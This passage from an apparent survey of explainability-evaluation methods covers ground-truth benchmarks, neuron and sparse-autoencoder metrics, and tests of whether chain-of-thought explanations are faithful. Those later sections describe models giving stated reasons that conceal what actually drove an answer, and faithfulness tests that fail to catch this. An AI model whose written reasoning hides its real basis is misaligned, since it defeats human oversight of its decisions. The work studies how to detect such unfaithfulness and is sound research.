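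A better reply to the objection is to test the model's behaviour. Bastings and colleagues showed that their models followed the shortcut and that nothing else in the text could predict the label. Sarpong and Commey value this protocol because it provides a controlled ground truth for what the model relies on, which human rationales alone cannot provide. The objection is therefore weak against a planted shortcut that the model has been shown to use, though the proof covers only inputs that contain the shortcut. It remains serious for benchmarks that rely on the designer's labels alone.

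### Features that help without predicting the label

A suppressor variable is a feature that is unrelated to the label but improves predictions by helping the model cancel noise in another feature. The twelve uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' synthetic data were suppressor variables.

For example, suppose a scanner adds a random amount of brightness to each X-ray. The value in a lung region is the disease signal plus the added brightness, and the value in an empty corner is the added brightness alone. A model that subtracts the corner value from the lung value recovers the disease signal exactly. If the disease signal is 1 and the added brightness is 2, the lung value is 3, the corner value is 2, and the model's score is 1.

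The corner contains no information about disease, so a designer would probably mark only the lung. But setting the corner to zero would raise the model's score from 1 to 3, so the model depends on it. Faithful attributions relative to an all-zero image are 3 for the lung and −2 for the corner. Their mass accuracy, calculated from absolute values, is 3/5, or 0.6. An explanation that assigned zero to the corner would get a perfect 1.0, so this benchmark would rank the less faithful explanation higher.

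The regions to include in the ground truth depend on what the auditor wants to know. If she wants to know what the classifier uses, the ground truth should include the corner, because changing it could alter a diagnosis. If she wants to know where the signs of disease are, the ground truth should leave the corner out, because highlighting it could mislead a doctor. A benchmark for faithfulness therefore has to include suppressors in the ground truth or avoid them. Designers can avoid them by making the irrelevant features independent of both the label and the relevant features. A network could still learn to use some irrelevant features by accident, so designers should test its behaviour too.

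### When there is nothing to learn

A benchmark can also use data with no correct features. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, created sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas, and gave them random labels. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 version, ten times each and recorded which token each explanation method ranked first. Since no position or token predicts the label, they expected the top choices to spread evenly.

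They measured position bias as the departure from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the full stops and commas, plain gradients scored 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, while integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. ModernBERT, the newer model, scored higher here, but it usually showed less position bias than BERT and more lexical bias, meaning a preference for particular tokens.

The study also tested two faithfulness metrics, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both were close to zero for all six explanation methods, so neither singled out the strongly biased gradients. This limits what the metrics can detect, but it may not be an error. If no token affects the output much, removing one should change little, whichever method chose it. Kamp and colleagues suggest that near-zero scores could instead serve as a warning that the model has learned nothing.

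The objection about labels applies here too. A network trained on random labels may still respond more strongly to the first token, and gradients that highlight it would then be correct. An uneven spread therefore does not by itself prove that a method is at fault. However, the methods disagreed about the same networks, so the networks cannot be the only source of bias.

The team also ran a test on real sentences about cause and effect. They joined three sentences with the same label in all six possible orders, so each sentence appeared equally often in every position. Both models learned this task almost perfectly, and the position biases were much smaller, at most 0.11 on ModernBERT for texts that described causes. The extreme results on random data are therefore a poor guide to how much bias to expect on a task the model has learned.

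### Do the results carry over to real tasks?

A method that finds a planted word or a cyan sphere may still fail on chest X-rays. Vandersmissen and Oramas consider ground truth the most accurate way to measure explanations, but warn that the datasets are often simpler than natural images. Their results on ImageNet photographs look quite different from those on the drawn scenes. On the photographs, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM were almost tied on ROAD, at 0.199 and 0.201. Grad-CAM did much better on a test that multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how much the network's confidence drops. The average drop was 15% for Grad-CAM and 66% for layer-wise relevance propagation. The two sets of results also came from different networks and metrics, and the photographs have no ground truth, so we cannot tell from this comparison which benchmark is misleading.

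The auditor can narrow the gap by planting a shortcut in data like her own. She could add a small artificial marker to some X-rays, assign their labels according to the marker, and train a copy of the classifier on the mixture. After checking that the copy relies on the marker, she could see whether Grad-CAM or integrated gradients highlights it more reliably. This test would closely match her worry about the metal token. It would not show how well either method finds diffuse cues, such as the traces of the hospital that Zech and colleagues found across most of the image, or whether a user who had not planted the marker would notice it.

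She could use the same copy to test a metric such as faithfulness correlation. On X-rays where the marker decides the output, the metric should score a map that highlights the marker higher than a map that highlights the lungs. If it doesn't, she should not use it to look for tokens.

### Large comparisons and average ranks

Several projects compare many methods at once. *OpenXAI* (2022) combines datasets, explanation methods and metrics with public leaderboards. It also includes a synthetic data generator, but as XAI-Units points out, its ground truth assumes the most accurate possible model. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues used a benchmark called LATEC to test 17 methods with 20 metrics across different model architectures and input types. They found a high risk that conflicting metrics would make rankings unreliable.

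Ranking the methods on each metric and averaging the ranks can hide a conflict between metrics, as results from Pereira and colleagues show. They compared three methods on 32 tabular datasets in 2026. The table gives the methods' average scores for one group of cases, those that all the models got wrong on datasets where the models generally did very well. The ranks, in brackets, and their averages are added here for illustration.

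| Metric | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.502 (2) | 0.209 (3) | 0.987 (1) |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.296 (1) | 0.309 (3) | 0.297 (2) |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.438 (2) | 1.456 (3) | 0.019 (1) |
| Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.360 (1) | 1.925 (3) | 0.521 (2) |
| Complexity (lower is better) | 4.970 (2) | 5.218 (3) | 2.570 (1) |
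| Average rank | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Feature ablation wins, but its lead depends on one metric, the faithfulness estimate. Feature ablation works like occlusion, and the faithfulness estimate checks attributions in much the same way. Pereira and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains the method's very high scores. Without the faithfulness estimate, feature ablation and LIME tie at 1.5. Without the complexity metric as well, which does not measure faithfulness, LIME wins by 1.33 to 1.67.

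Ranks also discard the size of each difference, so LIME's lead of 0.001 on selectivity counts as much as feature ablation's lead of 0.485 on the faithfulness estimate. The two sensitivity metrics are versions of the same test, so including both counts robustness twice. The average rank shows neither problem, nor does it show that different methods came first on different metrics. Vandersmissen and Oramas also found that the best method depended on the metric, and concluded that combining their metrics made it hard to rank explanations.

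### How settings can decide the winner

The settings of a metric can matter as much as the choice of metric. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) points out that researchers often accept several settings for the same test, so someone who wants to promote a method can try them all and report the most flattering one. A reader who sees only that setting would find nothing unusual about it. The paper defines this as an optimisation problem, which keeps the explanation fixed and searches the accepted settings for the one that gives it the highest score. It also defines a version that manipulates the scores of several methods together.

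Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that the settings of the insertion and deletion tests have only a limited effect on rankings, because they found average correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between versions of the tests. But they calculated these correlations across images, which does not show that the versions would rank the same method first.

An explanation method's settings can also change its rank in a benchmark. In the study by Arras and colleagues, integrated gradients came third of eleven entries, with a mass accuracy of 0.71, using a grey reference image. With a black reference image, which the method's inventors chose, its mass accuracy was 0.27, which would have put it ninth.

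Arras and colleagues report that they chose each method's best settings using the same ground truth they scored it against. This shows what each method can achieve, but an auditor has no ground truth to tune with. Tuning could also help some methods more than others, because SmoothGrad had up to 800 combinations of noise level, sample size, formula and way of merging the colour channels, while Grad-CAM had three. The team then applied the chosen settings to the complex questions without further tuning, and the order of the methods stayed largely the same, so tuning alone is unlikely to have produced the ranking.

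### What a benchmark should publish

Others can check a benchmark's ranking only if its creators publish the following:

- **The data, the trained models and the code that generated them.** With only the data, nobody can check what the models rely on.
- **Evidence that the models use the marked features.** This should include accuracy with and without those features, and a test of whether the unmarked ones matter.
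- **The rule behind the ground truth.** It should say how it treats suppressors and features that act together. Where several masks are defensible, the results for each should appear.
- **Every setting of the metrics and explanation methods.** Readers also need to know which alternatives the team tried, how it chose among them, and how each method did with its default settings. Ideally, the team would choose settings on one set of inputs and report scores on another.
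- **The excluded cases.** Arras and colleagues left out images for which Grad-CAM produced an empty map. That is a reasonable way to study the remaining maps, but an auditor would also want to know how often the method returned nothing.
- **The individual explanations and scores.** Klein and colleagues released 326,000 heatmaps and 378,000 metric scores, so other researchers can try a different way of combining the metrics or apply a new metric to the same maps.
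- **Results for each metric, dataset and training run.** If a single average decides the winner, readers should be able to see whether the order changes when they remove one metric or train the model again.

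## Checking metrics for explanations of neurons and learned features

The auditor may also want to look inside the classifier, for example to find out whether any part of it responds to the metal token. Each neuron in a network produces a number for every input, called its activation. Researchers explain a neuron by describing the inputs that activate it, such as "X-rays with a metal token". The metrics they use to score these descriptions raise the same questions of validity and reliability as metrics for heatmaps.

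### A neuron that responds to pets

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brought the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies into one framework, NeuronEval. Almost all of these methods compare a neuron's activation on each input with a label for whether the input shows the concept in the neuron's description. The labels may come from people, an existing dataset or another model.

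In their example, a neuron responds only to pets. The test collection has six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron is active on the first three. Three of the metrics are:

- **Recall:** the share of the inputs activating the neuron that show the concept.
- **Precision:** the share of the inputs showing the concept that activate the neuron.
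- **Intersection over union (IoU):** the number of inputs that show the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The description "animal" gets perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, and "dog" gets perfect precision because every picture of a dog activates the neuron. Only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than all the other descriptions.

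Descriptions of real neurons are sometimes too narrow and sometimes too broad. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a description that names only one of them is too narrow. If a neuron responds only to flying birds, "bird" is too broad.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks for metrics. Each starts with a neuron and its correct concept, then damages the labels:

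- **Missing-labels test:** remove the label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
- **Extra-labels test:** add the label to other inputs at random until about twice as many have it, which imitates a description that is too broad.

A sound metric's score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues put every metric on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted any drop of more than 0.001 as a fall. A metric passed if, in each test, its score fell for more than 90% of real neurons from vision and language models and more than 90% of simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. The table shows some of the results for real neurons, averaged over eight settings.

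| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

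Only five of the 18 metrics passed, and all five are marked as passing. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall.

Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron responds to 4 of 10,000 images, and the labels match it exactly. If we add the label to 4 more images, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9996. That drop is too small to count, because the labels and the neuron still agree on the other 9,996 images.

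The errors in the damaged labels are random, unlike those in real descriptions. But the results were almost the same when the team replaced the extra labels with those of a real broader category.

### Common practice and its blind spots

The failure of recall affects what may be the most common way to evaluate these descriptions. Researchers show people the inputs that most activate a neuron and ask whether the description fits them, which measures only recall. If the ten X-rays that most activate a neuron all show a metal token, the description "metal token" gets a perfect score, but so does "chest X-ray". The auditor also wouldn't find out if the neuron stayed inactive for most of the other X-rays with a token.

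Checking only the top inputs requires few labels, whereas a random sample can easily miss a rare concept. If a neuron is active on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain no active inputs. Some researchers therefore take half of the sample from the inputs with the highest activations and choose the other half at random. Correlation passes both tests on a random sample, but on this mixed sample its score fell for only 60.3% of neurons in the extra-labels test.

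For example, suppose a neuron responds to dogs, the proposed description is "animal", and 2% of the images show other animals. The mixed sample has 25 images that strongly activate the neuron, all of dogs, and 25 random ones. There is a 60% chance that none of the random images shows another animal, in which case "animal" gets the same score as "dog".

Tests that use an image generator tend to favour descriptions that are too narrow. To test the description "dog", a researcher generates pictures of dogs and checks whether they activate the neuron. If the neuron responds to pets in general, the description "dog" would still pass, because the test contains no cats.

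A metric that passes both sanity checks can still have other faults. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. If the pets neuron has an activation of 1 for pets and 0 for other animals, "pet" has a cosine similarity of 1 and "animal" has 0.71. Adding 1 to both activations lowers "pet" to 0.89 and raises "animal" to 0.95, so the wrong description scores higher. Correlation avoids this problem because adding a constant to every activation doesn't change it.

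The team also compared the metrics on neurons with known concepts, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. They measured how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). Recall scored only 0.67. Precision scored 0.80 despite failing the missing-labels test, perhaps because few of the incorrect descriptions were narrower versions of the correct one.

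All these metrics evaluate a description of what activates a neuron, but they do not test how the neuron affects the output. A neuron could respond to every metal token and nothing else without affecting the pneumonia score. To check for an effect, the auditor would have to change the neuron's activation and see whether the score changed.

### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features spread across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild the activations of one layer from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its encoder computes which features are active for an input. Its decoder stores a direction for each feature, which is a pattern of activations across the layer, and adds up the directions of the active features.

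A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe. Researchers usually have a language model write a description of each feature from the texts that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict which other texts, or which words in them, will activate the feature. The automatic interpretability score measures how good these predictions are.

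*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, describes a flaw that this kind of score can miss. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may activate on 95% of words starting with S and skip an arbitrary 5%, because another feature activates on those instead. The description is then slightly too broad, but a test with few or none of the skipped words would hardly show it.

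### Interpretable features in untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the randomisation checks for heatmaps to SAEs. They used Pythia, a 2023 family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights, then scored 100 features from each SAE.

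In many settings, especially with the larger models, trained and random models scored similarly. In the smallest models, the random versions scored clearly lower. A control replaced each word's usual representation with fresh random numbers every time the word occurred. The control scored close to chance, so the metric can detect features that have no consistent meaning.

A random network still receives real text, and a given word always enters it in the same form. An SAE can therefore find features that respond to a single word, and these are easy to describe correctly. To check for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across different words. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In random models, it was generally lower and did not increase in this way.

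The interpretability score may therefore be accurate for both kinds of model. It measures whether a description fits a feature, and "activates on the word 'dog'" may fit perfectly. But a high average score is not evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues make a similarly limited claim and do not argue that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

Karvonen and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on one layer of the Pythia model with a billion parameters, using more metrics. The trained model was only slightly ahead on automatic interpretability, but clearly ahead on most of the metrics that use labelled concepts, including these two:

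- **Sparse probing** selects the feature or few features that best separate two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how well they classify new texts.
- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. It switches off the features most related to gender and measures whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession on balanced data.

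An auditor who wanted to remove hospital cues from a classifier would care about a test like spurious correlation removal.

These results show that some metrics respond to what the language model has learned, but they do not measure how much the SAE contributes. A classifier given the layer's full activations was right 94% of the time on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so the trained model had an advantage in probing even without an SAE. The random model did better than the trained one on one metric, targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether switching off the features for one class leaves the other classes unaffected. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into that result because they designed the metrics to compare SAEs on a single model.

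### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what the SAE itself contributes. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if one of the SAE's directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

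In the more realistic of two versions, some features were much more common than others. All four SAE designs had an explained variance (the share of variation in the activations that their reconstructions captured) of about 71%. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 43%.

An SAE can rebuild activations well while missing most features because the common ones account for much of the data. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all feature activations. An auditor could therefore miss a rare cue even when using an SAE with a good reconstruction score.

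Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three partly random versions, mainly on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from 2024. One version had a decoder fixed at random directions, and another had a fixed random encoder. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

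The best partly random version scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Causal editing tests whether changing a few features can make the language model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

The best version was not the same one each time, as the results for one SAE design show.

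| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No partly random version matched the trained SAE on everything. Across the models and layers in the study's main tables, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so the remaining comparisons do not show that the versions are equally good.

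Another reply is that the partly random SAEs still learn a lot. A direction that stays within the 0.8 limit can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The frozen decoder also contains some information about the activations, because in the main results the team drew its random directions to match their overall pattern.

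The reply is especially strong for interpretability scores, because they depend on which inputs activate each feature, and the encoder determines that. In both versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder was still trained freely. When the encoder itself was random, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

The interpretability metric may also hide differences between trained and partly random SAEs, because descriptions that are too broad can score well on both. Korznikov and colleagues tested each description on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that did not, and reported the share of correct predictions. With equal numbers of each, that share equals balanced accuracy, which failed the extra-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues because its score fell for only 53.7% of neurons.

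The experiments are good evidence that a high score alone does not prove an SAE has found the model's real features. They do not show that SAEs find no real features. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the metrics, and suggest that anyone who proposes a new SAE should report how far it beats the partly random versions.

### Treating an explanation as a statistical estimate

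*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that these problems call for the same remedies as weak statistics in other sciences. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis falsely detected brain activity related to the people's emotions because it ran a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

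The paper proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, which needs a margin of error and a test against explicit alternatives. Researchers would first state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. They would then apply the same method to networks that lack the mechanism they claim to have found, such as copies with random weights, and calculate a p-value:

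p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than random guessing at every layer of BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

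The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already present in the words that enter the network and survives random processing. The comparison therefore shows what training added rather than what a probe can read.

The right randomised model to compare against depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether a result requires any training. Keeping the trained word representations and randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers add anything. In an experiment on place names with a small Pythia model, a probe on the word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. The figure fell to about 38% after those representations passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, which is evidence that they had learned something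 about geography.

Beating a random network is still a weak test, as the paper acknowledges, because wrong explanations can pass it, just as they can pass a randomisation check.

### When several explanations fit equally well

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out as the best of those under consideration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that most of the common methods produce explanations that are not identifiable, and that this is a deeper problem than chance findings. More data of the same kind makes an estimate more precise, but does not help choose between explanations that fit the data equally well.

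The paper gives the example of a network with an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, A and B, that each copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X. A researcher wants to know which parts produce the output, and tests each possible answer by setting the parts it leaves out to 0. The output is correct every time, whether the researcher keeps only A, only B, or both. Preferring the simplest explanation still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone.

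The researcher can break the tie by forcing a part to take a particular value and comparing the results with the real network.

| Explanation | Output when X = 0 and A is forced to 1 | Output when X = 1 and A is forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 1 | 1 |
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both parts matches the real network in both tests. The words "dull" and "slow" in the film-review example caused a similar problem.

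A researcher can also reduce the number of candidates by allowing only certain kinds of explanation, such as very simple ones. This makes a unique answer more likely, but the answer depends partly on the restriction. The paper accepts such choices as long as researchers report them. It acknowledges that someone could define the task so that a favoured explanation wins, and its safeguard is that readers could see this in the report.

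The auditor could face the same problem with a single neuron. Suppose it activates on every X-ray from one hospital, and all of that hospital's X-rays, but no others, show a metal token. The descriptions "metal token" and "X-ray from this hospital" then fit the same images, so correlation, IoU and every other metric in NeuronEval give them the same score. Collecting more X-rays from the same hospitals would not help, nor would comparing the classifier with 100 random networks. To tell the descriptions apart, she could erase the token from some X-rays and add it to others, then see which ones activate the neuron. If she cannot alter the images, she should report both descriptions.

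## Checking metrics for explanations written in words

Suppose the auditor's hospital also wants to use a language model that reads referral letters, marks each one urgent or routine, and writes its reasons. The model may write them after its answer, as a post-hoc explanation, or before it, as step-by-step reasoning called a chain of thought. In both cases, the text may cite the patient's chest pain even though a particular hospital's letterhead determined the answer.

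The usual metrics for highlighted words do not carry over to free-text explanations. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) points out that a tester can remove highlighted words from the input but cannot remove a free-text reason from it. It also matters whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. A chain of thought can affect the answer because the model generates it first, but a post-hoc explanation cannot because the answer already exists.

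### Four kinds of test

One kind of test edits the input and checks whether the explanation mentions the edit. Pepa Atanasova and others proposed it in 2023, and a simple version works as follows:

1. Insert a word into the letter, such as an adjective before a noun.
2. Run the model again and see whether its answer changes.
3. If it does, check whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. If not, count the explanation as unfaithful.

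A related test adds a hint, such as a note that a senior doctor considers the case routine, and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) left this test out of their comparison of metrics in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* because the result depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Both tests are also easy to pass by saying too much, since an explanation that repeated the whole letter would mention every inserted word.

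Another kind of test corrupts the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and others introduced four versions in 2023.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result if the reasoning is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replaces all the reasoning with dots | The answer changes |
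| Adding mistakes | Puts an error into one step and lets the model write the rest | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part and lets the model write the rest | The answer stays the same |

*CASE* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning more faithful, defines the filler-token score as the share of questions on which the answer changes. Other researchers measure how far the probability of the original answer falls, so if the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.9 with its reasoning and 0.6 with dots, the score is 0.3.

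These tests measure how much the answer depends on the text, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. On an easy letter, the model might reach the same answer without writing anything, so its reasoning could fail the test even if it correctly describes how the model got there. Passing unfaithful reasoning is the more dangerous error. If the letterhead leads the model to argue for "urgent", corrupting that argument may well change the answer, and the reasoning would then pass even though it never mentions the letterhead.

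Martin Tutek and others change the model's weights instead of the text, so that the model forgets the knowledge in one step of the reasoning, and then check whether the answer changes. Sun's thesis cites later work in which making the model forget irrelevant or shuffled text also changed the scores substantially, so some of the effect may come from general damage to the model.

Simulatability is how much more accurately an observer, either a person or another model, predicts the model's answers after reading the explanation. An explanation can raise this score by revealing the answer. An observer who reads "I marked this urgent because of the chest pain" can predict "urgent" whether or not the chest pain affected the model's answer. It is harder to raise the score this way when the observer has to predict answers for other, related letters, as in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

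Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank proposed CC-SHAP, which uses Shapley values to measure how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then calculates the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. If three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the explanation, the similarity is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. However, a high similarity does not show that the stated reason is true, because "the patient reports chest pain" and "the patient denies chest pain" could draw on the same input words to the same degree. CC-SHAP also inherits any errors in the measured contributions, and it needs too much computation for Sun and colleagues to have trained models with it.

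### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank object that most of these tests measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with each other. The tests compare the model's explanation with its answers, and none checks whether the same internal computation produced both. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more self-consistent, also treats several chain-of-thought tests as measures of self-consistency.

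The objection holds when an explanation passes a test. A model could have one mechanism that reacts to an inserted word when answering and a separate one that mentions unusual words when explaining, so its explanations would pass the editing test without describing how it reached the answer. The objection is weaker when an explanation fails. If an explanation implies that the letterhead made no difference, but changing the letterhead reverses the answer, the explanation is wrong whatever happened inside the model. The tests could therefore still be useful for catching unfaithful explanations, and several groups have studied whether they do catch them.

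### Pairs of explanations made by editing a model

Diagnosticity, the share of pairs in which a metric scores the more faithful explanation higher, requires an explanation known to be unfaithful. Random numbers served that purpose for attributions, but random text is not an explanation at all. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava solve the problem by changing what a model believes:

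1. Take a question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?"
2. Make two edited models, one that treats Berlin as the capital of France and one that treats London as the capital. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation to match each edit. "Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the Berlin model and unfaithful to the London model.
4. Apply the metric to both explanations using the Berlin model, and record whether the Berlin explanation gets the higher score.

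They used four tasks:

- **Fact-checking**, as in the example above.
- **Analogy.** Both models complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___" with France. One can use the fact that Paris is the capital. The other has had its capitals changed, so it should rely on Paris being a city in France.
- **Object counting.** The model counts the fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. One edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture, so the answer is still two.
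- **Multi-hop reasoning.** Each of 200 questions requires several facts, and the edits change one of them without changing the answer.

In the main experiments, they edited the models by stating the changed facts in the prompt. The table gives the diagnosticity of seven metrics for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, two small language models from 2024. CC-SHAP appears twice because it works for both kinds of explanation. Guessing would score 0.50.

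| Metric | Fact-checking (Qwen / Gemma) | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Editing the input | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
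| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

No metric beat guessing by a statistically significant margin in all eight columns, and many results were at or below 0.50. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.50 in all eight and significantly so in five, but it never exceeded 0.609. No metric did significantly better than chance on multi-hop reasoning, although with 200 questions a metric would have had to get about 57% of the pairs right to do so.

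In fact-checking, the filler-token test picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time on Qwen but 28% of the time on Gemma, so a tester who had validated it on Qwen would have been badly misled on Gemma. Early answering showed a similar gap, and Zaman and Srivastava suggest that its half-finished sentences may be out-of-distribution. The dots used in the filler-token test could be out-of-distribution too.

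The near-zero figures come mostly from ties. Simulatability and the editing test have only a few possible grades, so they often give both explanations in a pair the same grade, which diagnosticity counts as a failure. A metric that graded each explanation "faithful" or "unfaithful" at random would tie on half of the pairs and score only 0.25, so 0.50 is the wrong standard for it. Ties matter just as much for the corruption tests. Early answering scored 0.030 for Qwen on fact-checking when it recorded only changes of answer, but 0.752 when it recorded changes in probability. The editing test's zeros probably result from its set-up, because explanations written in advance cannot mention a word that the tester inserts later.

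The labels also depend on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. They assumed that a faithful explanation should have lower perplexity under the edited model than an unfaithful one. This was true for nearly all fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs. The analogy results are therefore unreliable, and CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 on that task is weak evidence in its favor.

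Perplexity measures only how well a text fits what the model expects, yet on fact-checking it picked the faithful explanation almost every time, far more often than any of the seven metrics. A future metric could therefore score very well on this test by detecting facts that the model finds unlikely, without measuring faithfulness. The seven metrics' low scores are more informative, because they often failed to separate two explanations that clearly differed in perplexity.

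The conclusion held when Zaman and Srivastava varied the set-up. When they edited Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, scores were lower but followed a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 on the three tasks they could repeat. Scores were also generally lower for explanations that the model wrote itself. They tried four of the metrics on Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters and found no consistent improvement with size.

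### Reasoning labelled by experts

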